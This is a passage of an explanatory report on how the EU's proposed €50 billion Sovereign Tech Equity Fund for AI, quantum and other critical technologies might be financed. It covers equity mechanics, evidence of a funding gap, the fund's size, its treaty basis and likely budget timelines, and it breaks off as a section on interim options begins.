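# Financing design of the EU Sovereign Tech Equity Fund

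## What the Commission announced and what remains undecided

The Sovereign Tech Equity Fund (STEF) is a planned European Union fund that would buy stakes in European companies working on artificial intelligence, quantum computing and other technologies the EU regards as critical. The European Commission announced it on 25 November 2026 together with the Quantum Act, a proposed regulation on quantum technology that would give the fund its legal basis. The fund's target size is €50 billion. The share that would come from public money is undecided, as are most of the other choices needed to set up the fund.

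The Financial Times first reported the plan, citing two officials, and the Commission confirmed it within hours, according to *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission presented the Quantum Act in Strasbourg the same day. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, told reporters there that "no company should be obliged to leave Europe due to lack of finance". Her remark reflects concern that Europe attracts only about 5% of the world's venture capital.

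Virkkunen also spoke of a "target scale" of €50 billion and called it a "sufficient starting point", according to *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum* (Gupta, 2026). A target is a sum to aim at, and a starting point is closer to a floor. The same figure also circulated that day as a ceiling. *EU plans €50 billion tech fund to reduce US, China dependence* (The News International, 2026), relaying the Financial Times, describes a fund of "up to" €50 billion. *Quantum Act* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026), published the same morning, reports that no official amount had been fixed. That is compatible with Virkkunen's remarks if "official" means an amount in a legal text or a budget, since she gave an ambition and the proposed law contains no such sum.

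### Equity, and how it differs from other public money

Equity is part ownership of a company. Investors who buy equity share in the gains if the company grows and can lose their whole investment if it fails. The company never has to repay the money. Most EU support for research and industry takes other forms, and a hypothetical company that needs €200 million illustrates the differences.

With a grant, a public body pays the €200 million for an agreed purpose and has no claim on later profits. With a loan, the company must repay the €200 million with interest. At 5%, the interest alone is €10 million a year, which a quantum company with hardly any sales may be unable to pay. With a guarantee, a bank makes the loan and a public guarantor promises to cover, say, 70% of the bank's loss. The guarantor pays nothing unless the company defaults. If the bank then recovers none of the loan, the guarantor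 pays €140 million.

If a fund instead buys €200 million of new shares in a company that the parties value at €800 million beforehand, the company is then worth €1 billion and the fund owns 20% of it. If a buyer later pays €3 billion for the whole company, the fund receives €600 million, three times its investment, provided the company has issued no further shares in the meantime. If the company collapses, lenders have first claim on whatever is left and the fund probably gets nothing.

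According to Kitson (2026), in *EU plans to set up €50bn fund to support European tech companies*, the fund aims to acquire substantial stakes in companies so that they stay based in Europe. Shares usually also carry votes, which a large shareholder can use to oppose a sale or a move abroad, whereas a grant-giver has only the conditions it wrote into the grant.

The EU already has a smaller vehicle of this type, the Scaleup Europe Fund, which is managed by the Swedish investment firm EQT and has a €5 billion target. It works on commercial terms and takes direct stakes, typically of more than €100 million per company and possibly with board seats, according to the Scottish Rural Network's *€5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund set to boost European tech growth*. STEF would go further. One official told the Financial Times that it would be long-term, stable investment in risky assets, the complete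 opposite of what the EU usually does.

### How a fund collects its money

An equity fund pools money from several investors, and a manager uses it to buy stakes in companies. The EU, governments and other investors would therefore own shares of STEF, which would own shares of companies. When a portfolio company is sold, the proceeds go to the fund and then to its investors, under rules they agree on at the start.

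Investors in a private equity fund usually sign a commitment, a binding promise to pay up to a stated sum when the manager asks for it, rather than paying the full sum on the first day. The manager "calls" part of that sum each time the fund is about to buy a stake or has costs to cover. For example, an investor who commits €100 million to a €1 billion fund holds a tenth of it. When the manager buys a stake for €150 million, the investor pays in €15 million. The investor pays another €20 million for a second stake costing €200 million, and has now paid €35 million and still owes up to €65 million. If the first stake later sells for €450 million, the investor's share is €45 million before fees.

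Managers of this kind of fund commonly hold a "first close" once they have enough commitments to start investing, and admit more investors over the following months. A fund with a €50 billion target could therefore start investing with far less, and might never reach the target.

A fund's target is what its organisers hope to raise, its commitments are what investors have bound themselves to pay, and its paid-in capital is what they have actually transferred. These sums can differ widely, as the smaller Scaleup Europe Fund shows. PE Insights' *EU launches €5bn fund to back European scale-ups* reports that, at the planning stage, Denmark's sovereign fund EIFO, the Spanish holding company Criteria Caixa and the Novo Nordisk Foundation were discussing taking part, and the European Investment Bank was considering it. None of this was yet a commitment, but the Commission was already speaking of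 an eventual €25 billion.

Only STEF's target size of €50 billion is public. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, supports that figure, but his support does not oblige France to pay any of it. The Commission has not decided whether STEF will collect money through commitments and capital calls or take another form, such as an institution with its own paid-in capital.

### The institutions behind the public money

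The Commission cannot create a €50 billion fund alone. It proposes EU laws and the EU budget, and runs most of the spending programmes once others have approved them. The Quantum Act needs the approval of the European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states. The EU's part of the money depends on the next long-term budget, for 2028 to 2034.

The EIB Group consists of the European Investment Bank (EIB), which the member states own, and its subsidiary, the European Investment Fund (EIF). The EIB mainly lends. The EIF specialises in smaller companies, and much of its work is investing in funds run by private managers. In June 2025, for example, the EIF (2025) announced a €30 million investment in Quantonation II, a French fund for young quantum and physics companies. It made the investment under InvestEU, a programme that uses an EU budget guarantee to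 back investments by the EIB Group and other partners. In this transaction, the EU budget carried risk, the EIF chose the fund, and a private manager chose the companies.

The EIB Group has also worked on a much larger scale. The EIF's *Europe launches investment alliance to mobilise €80 billion for tech scale-ups* describes the second phase of the European Tech Champions Initiative, which invests in large growth funds. All 27 EU governments support it. The total of up to €80 billion includes money expected from institutional investors and asset managers, so the EIB Group and the governments would provide only part of it.

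Member states finance most of the EU budget, own the EIB, vote on the law in the Council, and can invest directly through national funds such as Denmark's EIFO. Their money might therefore reach STEF through the EU budget, the EIB or a national fund. Any statement about "member state money" in STEF is incomplete unless it specifies the route, because the route determines who has a say in choosing investments and who bears the loss when one fails.

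### Which technologies the fund would cover

STEF is intended to cover more than AI and quantum computing, the two fields named in early reports. Virkkunen said it would extend beyond quantum to all technologies the EU deems critical. The other candidates include chips, AI, cybersecurity and biotechnology, according to GeekRadar's *Europe’s Quantum Act has a €50 billion target* (2026), which draws on the Commission's FAQ. No split of the target among these technologies is publicly known, and GeekRadar notes that the headline figure does not commit a specific sum to quantum.

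The proposed law appears to be narrower than the announced scope, at least in the phrase quoted most directly. *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026), an article on the investment site HedgeCo.Net, quotes the Quantum Act as referring to "equity financing for strategic quantum companies and projects under STEF". Read alone, that wording lets STEF finance quantum companies but does not obviously let it take a stake in a biotechnology firm. The rest of the proposal or a later legal act may allow this, so the difference is worth checking when the details appear.

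### How firm each statement is

The Commission's own documents are the most authoritative source on the fund but give the least detail. *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund*, the short notice the European Commission published on 25 November, has one sentence on the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund (STEF), which says the proposal "lays the groundwork" for it. The notice gives no amount or date and refers readers to the full press release (IP/26/2567), the FAQ and the legal proposal. Xinhua's *EU proposes Quantum Act to boost quantum technology industry* (2026), drawing on the Commission's statements, adds that the Commission would set up the fund with the EIB Group, member states and "other partners". GeekRadar's account of the proposal presents even the EU's own participation only as a possibility, saying the EU "could" take a stake in STEF alongside governments and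 other public or private investors.

The 94-page proposal sets aside no money for research or companies and leaves that funding to the next long-term budget, according to *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies?* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Virkkunen is responsible for the file and spoke on the record, so her remarks are fairly reliable evidence that the Commission wants a €50 billion target and a broad scope. They do not bind the governments or the Parliament.

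Much of what makes the fund interesting to investors comes from unnamed officials. Two told the Financial Times that STEF would make larger, riskier and longer-term investments than existing EU schemes. One of them, as Kommersant's *FT* (2026) relays the report, said the Commission planned to use EU money as seed capital and aimed to mobilise up to €6 for every euro put in. A Commission official who briefed reporters wanted public funding to act "as a catalyst to crowd in private capital", meaning to attract private investment that would not otherwise happen. The same official said Europe lacked "larger tickets", a ticket being the amount a fund invests in one company at a time. The European Innovation Council, the EU's programme for young technology companies, offers tickets of up to €30 million, and the Scaleup Europe Fund offers up to €300 million.

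These officials presumably knew the internal plans, and their accounts are consistent. But Kommersant also reports that the funding details were still under discussion, and the Commission can drop an idea raised by an anonymous official without having to retract anything. The ratio and the ticket size are best read as working assumptions inside the Commission in November 2026.

The start date has even less support. Gupta writes that the money would start "by 2028" but cites no source. The date is plausible because the next long-term budget begins that year.

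### February 2027 and the open points

Details of the fund are due in February 2027, with the timing linked to a meeting of EU leaders on competitiveness in Belgium. Heads of government can endorse a design there and signal whether their countries would pay into the fund, but they cannot adopt the Quantum Act. Gupta reports that they failed to agree on the EU's long-term budget the night after the announcement. If that dispute is still unresolved in February, the Commission may have to present a structure for the fund without a firm figure for the EU's contribution.

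Even after the details are published, much work would remain before STEF's first purchase. The organisers of the Scaleup Europe Fund, which is a tenth of STEF's size, expected to appoint a manager by January 2026. The Commission completed the last legal steps on 4 August, according to its *Scaleup Europe Fund to start making investments* (2026), and the first investments followed in the autumn, beginning with the Finnish satellite company ICEYE. In addition to these steps, STEF needs a new law and a new budget.

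The table sets out the main open points as they stood after the announcement.

| Point | What is known | What is undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Public share | Unnamed officials want EU money to serve as seed capital | The amounts from the EU budget, the EIB Group and member states |
| Contributors | The Commission names the EIB Group, member states and "other partners" | Which governments and private investors will commit, and how much |
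| Investor terms | Public money is meant to attract private capital | How investors share gains, losses and votes |
| Manager | No manager announced | A public institution, a private firm or a new body |
| Ticket size | An unnamed official wants larger tickets than existing EU schemes offer | The minimum and maximum per company |
| Start date | "By 2028", according to Gupta, without a stated source | The dates of the first commitments and the first purchase |

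## Showing the need and setting the fund's size

Before EU budget money can go into the fund, the Commission has to show that companies need it. The Financial Regulation, which sets the general rules for the EU budget, allows equity instruments only where they address a market failure or a "sub-optimal investment situation", and it requires an evaluation beforehand. A market failure here means that private investors, acting rationally in their own interest, don't fund companies that society as a whole would gain from funding. One common cause is that part of the benefit goes to outsiders. For example, a quantum company may train engineers who later work for its competitors, and its shareholders earn nothing from that.

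The rule guards against two mistakes. If three private funds are ready to invest €500 million in a chip company and STEF invests first, public money changes only who owns the shares. If the same funds have turned the company down because its product does not work, STEF will probably lose the €500 million it invests.

Lower investment in Europe than in the United States is therefore weak evidence of a need for STEF, since it could reflect either a shortage of investors or a shortage of companies worth investing in. The assessment has to identify viable companies that cannot raise sums of the size STEF would offer, explain why investors hold back, and show that a new shareholder would remove the obstacle. It also has to deduct the financing that existing public funds already provide.

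The Commission has started this work for quantum technology. It opened a consultation on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission opens initial call for evidence to shape its legislation*. The *Call for evidence for an impact assessment*, from the Commission's quantum unit, concerns the Quantum Act. STEF is also supposed to buy stakes in AI, chip and biotechnology companies, and evidence about quantum start-ups cannot show a shortage of capital in those sectors.

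### The ladder of EU tickets

The Commission has publicly justified the fund by arguing that no EU programme makes single investments above €300 million, the limit of the Scaleup Europe Fund. That limit is ten times the European Innovation Council's (EIC). *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* reports that the official who briefed reporters on this also said quantum companies often find growth capital outside Europe.

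Smaller funding rounds are better supplied, though not evenly. Start-ups can easily get their earliest funding from public sources, according to the European Commission's *Quantum Europe Strategy* (2025), and the EIC devoted about €350 million to young quantum companies between 2021 and 2024. Between the EIC's limit of €30 million and the Scaleup Europe Fund's usual minimum of about €100 million, the EU invests indirectly through the European Tech Champions Initiative, whose funds back companies seeking more than €50 million.

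Companies may be able to raise €400 million even though no EU programme makes single investments of that size. Mistral AI, the French developer of language models, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, including €1.3 billion from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. The assessment will have to count such deals, although one deal with an industrial partner does not show that companies can generally raise this much.

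The small size of Europe's private funds is a better argument. A manager who wants to spread the risk over 20 companies can put 5% of the fund into each. A €1 billion fund can then invest €50 million per company, while investing €500 million per company takes a €10 billion fund. *The scale-up gap* (Fratto, Gatti et al., 2024), a study for the EIB, counted the venture capital funds that opened between 2013 and 2023 and found 137 larger than $1 billion in the United States and 11 in the EU. None of the EU funds reached $5 billion. Only five of the American ones did, so US companies that raise billions must get much of the money from other kinds of investor, such as large technology groups.

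### How large the funding gap is

The same EIB study is the main source for the claim that European companies raise half as much as American ones. Fratto and colleagues used PitchBook, a commercial database of investment deals, and defined a scale-up as a company that had closed a deal at a valuation between $500 million and $10 billion. They found 261 such companies in the EU, 248 in San Francisco and 70 in London. Their main comparison covered only companies at least ten years old and used the total capital each had raised since it was founded.

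The averages were similar up to the fifth year. After that the San Francisco companies pulled ahead, and by the tenth year the EU companies had raised 50% less. The difference remained after controlling for industry, founding year and calendar year. Controlling for industry matters because information technology firms make up 66% of the San Francisco sample and only 34% of the EU one.

The study has limits that matter for STEF. It compares a whole continent with the world's strongest start-up region. It covers only companies that had already succeeded, so it cannot show how many good ones stalled earlier for lack of money. Its company data end in September 2023, before the Scaleup Europe Fund existed. The EIB also has an interest in the result because it runs several of the programmes the study recommends.

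The national figures need checking before use. Fratto and colleagues put the gap at 29% in Germany and 60% in the Benelux countries. Mack (2024), in a policy brief on clean technology companies, gives 71% for Germany and 40% for Benelux. The two figures for each place add up to 100%, so one text has probably reported the shortfall and the other the share of San Francisco's total that companies raised. Germany's gap is either the smallest or the largest in the ranking, depending on which reading is correct.

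The EIB study found that EU companies whose main investor came from outside the EU raised capital no faster than those with a domestic investor. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's diagnosis that a lack of European investors slows companies down, because companies that found foreign money should then have raised capital faster. Foreign investors may have chosen companies that differed in other ways, but the finding doesn't support the idea that a European shareholder would speed up growth.

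The case for STEF is stronger on ownership. A foreign investor led, or was the only investor in, 82% of the deals in which EU companies passed the $500 million mark, compared with 14% in San Francisco. Foreign buyers also acquired more than 60% of the EU scale-ups that were sold. A government that worries about control of critical technology can object to those figures even if the companies got all the money they wanted. But London's share of foreign-led deals was 80%, so a leading technology centre can depend on foreign investors almost as heavily as the EU does.

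Europe also has far fewer large young companies. Between 2021 and 2023, PitchBook recorded deals by 178 EU companies valued between $500 million and $10 billion, and by 1,496 American ones. The gap starts much earlier in companies' growth. European companies are nearly as likely as American ones to raise some initial investment, but only half as likely to reach a round of $15 million or more, according to Real Instituto Elcano's *Scaling needs scale*. A fund that invests more than €300 million at a time would reach companies long after that stage.

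The contrast is sharper in quantum technology. EU start-ups attracted €1.1 billion of private money in 2025 and American ones €7 billion, according to Commission figures cited in 刘 (2026), *欧盟委员会提出《量子法案》草案 拟设立最高500亿欧元主权科技股权基金*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. But the same article ranks Europe ahead of the United States and behind China in public investment, with €8.6 billion expected in the EU this year. That figure is hard to reconcile with the €11 billion that the European Commission counted for the previous five years combined, so the ranking is safer to use than the amount.

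### Two figures of 5%

Coverage of STEF gives 5% as both Europe's share of all venture capital and its share of quantum funding. The quantum figure is quoted correctly from the European Commission, which wrote in July 2025 that Europe attracts 5% of global private quantum funding and the United States more than 50%.

Venture capital funds based in the EU accounted for 5% of the money such funds raised worldwide between 2013 and 2023, according to Fratto and colleagues. Companies in the EU received 8.1%, because foreign funds invest more in the EU than EU funds invest abroad. The 5% figure is therefore narrower than most reports suggest. Saying that Europe "attracts" 5% of the world's venture capital confuses the share EU funds raise with the share EU companies receive.

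The 5% given for the EU's share in quantum does not fit the 2025 amounts. If €1.1 billion had been 5% of the world total that year, the total would have been €22 billion, and the American €7 billion would have been about 32% of it, less than half. If the United States did take more than half, the EU's share was at least about 8%. The 5% must therefore describe earlier years or a different set of companies.

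### Other explanations for the gap

Each rival explanation for the gap implies a different remedy, and in some of them a large equity fund would do little.

Investors put money into young companies only if they expect to sell their shares later, so a shortage of stock-market listings and buyers could discourage them from investing. The EIB data only partly support the idea that the EU has such a shortage. About 25% of the EU scale-ups had gone public, compared with 20% in San Francisco, and buyers had acquired 26% in both places. But Europe lacks exits at home, as about 38% of the EU companies that went public did so on a foreign exchange, most often in the United States. The Finnish quantum computer maker IQM has announced plans to list there too, according to Newswav's *Europe urged to boost quantum investment amid funding gap*. STEF could delay such a move, but it would eventually need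 a buyer for its own stake.

Fragmented national markets are a second possible explanation. In a study published in January 2026, the EIB asked founders and executives why innovative companies leave the EU. They often named access to capital, but also closeness to a large unified market, simpler rules and experienced sales staff, according to Agence Europe's *Startup executives find European Union too fragmented, bureaucratic and risk-averse*. Equity helps only with access to capital. Capital also seems to cross borders within the EU more easily than goods and services do. EU venture funds raise 43% of their capital in their own country and another 37% elsewhere in the EU, according to Fratto and colleagues, although they could trace the origin of only a tenth of the capital.

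The weakness may also lie in how Europeans save. Household financial assets amount to 2.3 times annual output in the EU and more than five times in the United States, largely because Europeans rely more on public pensions. EU households also keep about 30% of those assets in cash or similar holdings, against 12% in America. Private pension funds are well suited to long-term investment in risky companies, but Europe's have less money to invest. Reform would address this cause directly, but slowly. The EIC Scaling Club, an EU-backed network for technology companies, warns that integrating capital markets may not relieve the shortages that companies face now. This supports using STEF to provide capital in the meantime, though the fund would have to keep doing so until the reforms took effect.

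Weak demand is the most serious rival explanation. The European Commission found that European quantum start-ups suffer from unstable revenue, limited industrial demand and too few large customers willing to buy early, as well as a shortage of capital. The world market for quantum technology is worth only €2 billion to €3 billion a year. If a company spends €100 million a year more than it earns, a €500 million investment keeps it going for five years. If customers have still not appeared by then, it needs another investment.

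Clean technology is the one segment in which Fratto and colleagues found European venture investment comparable to the American level, even though its companies face the same stock exchanges, national borders and pension systems as other European companies. They attribute this to regulation, subsidies, strong domestic demand and some large one-off investments. The one-off investments weaken the comparison, and high investment does not guarantee that the companies survive. Still, the case suggests that private investment in Europe can reach American levels without pension reform when investors see a market.

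### The CEPS proposal

The Brussels think tank CEPS combined the arguments about capital and demand eight months before the Commission announced STEF. Its March paper, *The EU should create a Quantum Sovereign Fund* (2026), describes a coordination failure. Customers hesitate to buy quantum technology before it is mature, and investors hesitate to finance it before they see credible revenue. Companies run out of money while each side waits for the other, even where both would gain by moving together.

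CEPS proposed a dedicated fund within InvestEU, the EU's investment guarantee programme, to invest alside private investors in companies moving from the laboratory to industrial production. The investments would be paired with public purchasing, for example for EuroQCI, the planned European network for secure quantum communication. If a public buyer committed to several years of orders from European suppliers, investors would have the prospect of revenue they were waiting for.

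This explains the market failure better than a comparison with San Francisco does, because it identifies what prevents the investment and what would allow it. But CEPS did not say how large its fund should be or how many companies are in this position. Its argument also covers only quantum technology. An AI company with paying customers faces a different problem, and a fund for all critical technologies would need a separate justification for each.

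Others in the debate over the Quantum Act emphasised different points. In July, France and Germany listed public procurement and financing among seven priorities for the Act, according to *EU Quantum Act needs procurement, funding, governance focus, say France and Germany* (Tar and Newman, 2026). In *Tech-Souveränität* (Kettemann, Gasser and colleagues, 2026), researchers commenting on the finished proposal thought that a quantum industry now depends on reliable framework conditions. Daiva Rakauskaitė, a fund manager at Aneli Capital, opposed any regulation of such a young market and wanted start-ups to be free to move fast. Gupta is sceptical of relying on private investors and argues that the EU meets its targets when it buys an asset or guarantees a market, but misses them when it depends on private money.

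The Commission has taken up part of the demand argument. According to Stanciuc, the Quantum Act would reserve public quantum contracts for European suppliers by excluding companies under non-EU control. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) announced separate laws in June, with measures to raise demand for chips and to steer governments towards European cloud services where necessary. These plans still lack the link that CEPS wanted between buying a company's shares and ordering its products.

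### Whether €50 billion is the right size

The Commission has not published a calculation that leads to €50 billion, and the available yardsticks give very different answers.

The largest estimate of the need comes from the Commission, whose president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in November that Europe needs at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty. STEF's target of €50 billion is a tenth of that. The comparison is loose, because sovereignty in this sense also requires chip plants and data centres, which companies can finance partly with loans and grants. STEF would also invest alongside others in most funding rounds. If it supplied a third of the money in each round, its €50 billion would be part of €150 billion of investment, still less than a third of the estimate.

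A second calculation uses the EIB study, which found that venture investment in scale-ups was 0.03% of annual output in the EU and about 0.19% in the United States. In an EU economy of roughly €18 trillion, that gap is about €29 billion a year. If STEF invested its €50 billion evenly over the seven years of the next long-term budget, it would invest about €7 billion a year and close a quarter of the gap. In 2021, the EIB estimated the investment shortfall in AI and blockchain at €5 billion to €10 billion a year, according to The Paypers' *EIB says European org and govt are underinvesting in AI and blockchain*. That is €35 billion to €70 billion over seven years, but the estimate predates the surge in spending on large AI models.

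€50 billion would be far too much for quantum technology alone. It equals about 45 years of private investment in EU quantum start-ups at the 2025 rate. The European Commission counted around 70 European quantum start-ups and scale-ups, so an equal split would give each more than €700 million.

STEF's €50 billion target is small for the most expensive kind of AI. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, raised $30 billion (about €25 billion) in a single round in February 2026, which is half of STEF's target. STEF could have led Mistral's 2025 round by investing €1 billion and had €49 billion left, but it could not finance a European competitor on the American scale without giving up most of its other purposes.

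The number of companies STEF could support depends on the ticket size and on how much of its target it raises. €50 billion would fund 100 investments of €500 million or 50 of €1 billion. In practice, a fund also has running costs and reserves money for later rounds in companies it already owns. For illustration, the table assumes that costs take 10% of the capital and reserves take a third of the rest, which leaves 60% for first investments.

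| Capital raised | Available for first investments | Tickets of €500 million | Tickets of €1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 billion | €6 billion | 12 | 6 |
| €25 billion | €15 billion | 30 | 15 |
| €50 billion | €30 billion | 60 | 30 |

Europe may not yet have 60 suitable companies. If STEF paid €500 million for a 20% stake, the company would have to be worth €2.5 billion, and if it paid €1 billion, €5 billion. The EIB counted 178 EU companies for 2021 to 2023, but it included companies valued at as little as $500 million, so many would be too small. Others, such as the ride-hailing service Bolt, hardly count as critical technology. The number has probably changed since then, and governments would learn more from a current count of eligible companies, broken down by technology and by how much they are trying to raise, than from another comparison with San Francisco. Until the Commission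 produces such a count, the evidence fits a fund that starts well below €50 billion and grows as more companies reach the necessary size.

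## Obtaining the legal basis and the EU budget money

The EU can pay into STEF only if a law authorises the payment and the budget covers it. Article 310 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) requires a binding act that provides a legal basis for the action before the EU can spend budget money on it. The two decisions follow different voting rules, so the EU could authorise the fund to invest without giving it any capital, or budget money for the fund that it cannot legally spend.

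### What the Quantum Act does for the fund

Accounts differ on how much of STEF's legal basis the proposed Quantum Act provides. The European Commission says the proposal lays the groundwork for STEF, and Le Monde Informatique reports that it lays the fund's legal foundations. Xinhua reports that the Commission is laying the groundwork "alongside" the law. Adopting the Act may be enough to let the EU invest under the first account, but under Xinhua's, STEF needs another legal act with its own proposal and votes.

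*European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* quotes the Act's clause on equity for strategic quantum companies "under STEF". This clause fits the second account better, because it treats quantum companies as users of a fund that some other provision defines. To take part in STEF, the Commission would need the power to sign the fund's founding agreement on the EU's behalf, to pay in money or give a guarantee, and to entrust the management to someone else. The law should also set out what happens to the EU's share of the proceeds when the fund sells a stake. A reader checking the proposal should look for an article that grants these powers, because a law can mention a fund without creating it.

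The Act creates a "strategic project" status that could matter for access to the fund. Market-ready projects can receive this status, which gives them easier access to EU funding for scaling up production, according to Stanciuc. *EU unveils Quantum Act to turn Europe's research lead into industry* (Stanciuc, 2026), a report on the launch, says that the status "unlocks" funding. "Easier access" is the safer wording because the Act itself contains no money. STEF might later make the status a condition for investing in quantum companies, but the Commission has not announced this.

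### The treaty articles and the limits of a quantum law

Every EU law must be based on a treaty article that gives the EU power to act. In a briefing for the European Parliament dated five days before the proposal, De Luca and Evroux (2026) report that the Commission prepared the Quantum Act under Articles 173, 180 and 184 TFEU. Parliament's overview of the file lists this basis as "indicative". The binding list is in the opening lines of the proposal, and Parliament and the Council can still change it.

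Article 180 covers cooperation in research, and Article 184 allows extra research programmes that only some member states join and pay for. Neither is an obvious basis for buying shares in a company that is past the research stage. Article 173, which covers the competitiveness of industry and names no sector, is a better fit. Parliament and the Council already used it in 2014 to let the EU buy new shares in the European Investment Fund.

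But Article 173 excludes measures that harmonise national laws, which a fund does not need, and measures that could distort competition, a more serious limit for a €50 billion investor. A company that STEF turned down could argue that public money had favoured its rival. The Commission could more easily defend the fund if it invested on terms that private investors also accept.

The treaty therefore probably allows the EU to take part in a fund for AI, chips and biotechnology. Whether the Quantum Act can authorise this depends on the Act's stated purpose, because the EU's Court of Justice checks a legal basis against the aim and content of the measure. An article on buying shares in biotechnology companies would fit poorly in a regulation whose stated aim, definitions and impact assessment all concern quantum technology. The drafters could widen the Act's purpose to critical technologies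 in general, but that would reopen a text the Commission has prepared for more than a year. They could also limit the Act to the quantum part of STEF and authorise the rest elsewhere.

The preparatory work points towards the narrower solution. De Luca and Evroux describe three options for securing investment. The first leaves investment to private finance. The second uses national money and occasional EU money for a limited expansion of pilot production lines. The third and most ambitious creates dedicated EU tools that combine EU and national funding for strategic research and production projects. An equity fund is compatible with the third option, but the briefing presents that option as a measure for the quantum industry.

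The European Competitiveness Fund (ECF), a proposed spending programme for 2028 to 2034, would suit the other technologies better. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on establishing the European Competitiveness Fund* (2025) would repeal the regulations behind the EU's current programmes for health, digital technology, defence research and the environment, and replace those programmes with one fund. A law that broad can cover both biotechnology and AI within its purpose.

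### How the law passes, and how the budget does

The Quantum Act goes through the ordinary legislative procedure. A parliamentary committee and a working group of national officials each review the text and propose changes. Parliament settles its position by a majority of the votes cast. In the Council, 15 of the 27 governments, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must agree, so no single government can block the Act. Negotiators from Parliament and the Council then work out a common text with the Commission's help, and both institutions vote on it.

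The long-term budget, by contrast, requires unanimity in the Council under Article 312 TFEU, after Parliament has consented by a majority of all its members (at least 361 of 720). A government that loses the vote on the Quantum Act can therefore still veto a budget that pays for STEF. Reluctant governments thus have more influence over the fund's money than over its legal powers, and STEF becomes one item in a negotiation that also covers farm payments, regional aid and defence.

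The proposed Quantum Act sets no budget because the EU's current long-term budget ends in 2027 and governments have not yet agreed the total for the next one. According to Xinhua, the Commission said future quantum funding depends on the long-term budget and the rules of the relevant programmes. The long-term budget sets yearly ceilings for broad categories of spending. A programme law such as the ECF regulation then assigns money to purposes and sets the form in which the EU may spend it, and the annual budget releases the money.

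The annual budget also sets separate limits on what the EU may promise and what it may pay. Suppose the EU promises STEF €1 billion in 2028, and the manager calls €100 million that year and €250 million in 2029. The 2028 budget must then allow a promise of €1 billion but a payment of only €100 million, and the 2029 budget must cover the €250 million. Later budgets must cover the remaining €650 million as the manager calls it. The EU can therefore make a large promise in a year with little spare cash, but this leaves less for other programmes in the years when the manager calls the money.

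### The budget talks in December 2026

EU leaders discussed the long-term budget at the European Council in the week of the announcement but, as Gupta reported, failed to agree. As of early December, therefore, neither the total nor any amount for STEF has been decided.

The ECF's legal text has advanced further than its budget. The Council of the EU's *Regulation establishing European Competitiveness Fund (ECF)* (2026) records the "partial general approach" that ministers reached on 16 June. A general approach is the governments' position for negotiations with Parliament. It is partial when they leave some provisions open, and the open provisions normally include the amounts when a law is tied to the long-term budget.

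Timing is a further problem for STEF. The Commission proposed the ECF 16 months before it announced the equity fund, and ministers took their position on the ECF five months before the announcement. Unless the ECF's general provisions already allow the EU to buy into such a fund, negotiators will have to add the wording late in the process. Quantum technology is better placed. De Luca and Evroux list the ECF, the research programme Horizon Europe and the European Defence Fund among the expected sources of quantum funding after 2027.

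France has so far supported the fund more clearly than any other government, but neither Macron's backing for the target nor the Franco-German paper that Tar and Newman reported on commits France to a larger EU budget. For every €1 billion that the EU pays into STEF, a country that finances 15% of the budget contributes an extra €150 million if the budget grows by the full amount. If the budget stays the same size, the country pays nothing extra, but other programmes lose €1 billion, possibly including ones that benefit its own farmers or regions.

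A government that wants a smaller budget can therefore welcome STEF in public while opposing the increase that would pay for it. It can also argue that a fund meant to attract private capital should need little public money. The Commission will find that argument hard to answer because its own officials have presented the EU's contribution as seed capital.

### From February 2027 to a first payment

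Official dates for this file have slipped before. The Commission first planned to propose the Quantum Act in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Parliament's overview. In September, *EU Quantum Act could arrive this year to support industry scale-up* (Tar, 2026) reported that internal delays could push the proposal into 2027. The proposal came in late November, about five months late. The Scaleup Europe Fund slipped by a similar amount. Its organisers hoped to make the first investments in spring 2026, according to The Quantum Insider's *European Commission Partners With Private Investors to Build Multi-billion Scaleup Europe Fund*, but made them in the autumn.

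The European Chips Act, an earlier industrial law for a single technology, gives a better basis for an estimate. It took 19 months from the Commission's proposal in February 2022 to enter into force. At that pace, the Quantum Act would apply from about July 2028. The ECF has moved no faster, since governments took 11 months to reach even a partial position.

Under the current long-term budget, the InvestEU guarantee took about 20 months to go from political deal to usable money. Leaders agreed on the budget in July 2020, five months before it began. Parliament and the Council adopted the InvestEU law in March 2021, and the Commission signed the guarantee agreement with the EIB Group in March 2022. If the next budget, which starts in January 2028, follows the same timetable, leaders would reach a deal in July 2027 and a guarantee agreement would be signed in March 2029.

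The table gives three estimates based on these precedents. The first assumes that the Commission negotiates the fund's contracts while Parliament and the Council are still working on the laws. The third assumes that leaders settle the budget about a year later than they did last time.

| Step | Fast | At the pace of earlier files | With a late budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders agree on the long-term budget | Spring 2027 | July 2027 | Mid-2028 |
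| Quantum Act enters into force | End of 2027 | July 2028 | Late 2028 |
| Law for the spending programme enters into force | January 2028 | March 2028 | Early 2029 |
| Commission signs the fund's agreements | Mid-2028 | March 2029 | Early 2030 |
| EU makes its first payment | Late 2028 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2030 |

A start "by 2028", the date Gupta gives, is possible only on the fast path. Mid-2029 is a more realistic date for money from the next EU budget.

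A late budget would hurt STEF more than it would hurt an established programme. If governments miss the deadline, the treaty extends the spending ceilings of 2027. If the EU also has no annual budget, each month it can spend on each budget chapter up to a twelfth of what that chapter received the year before. A programme with €1.2 billion in 2027 could continue at €100 million a month. A new chapter for STEF would have received nothing in 2027, so STEF would get no money under this rule.

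### Ways to start earlier or with less cash

The Commission has announced no interim arrangement. The options below are known from other EU funds.

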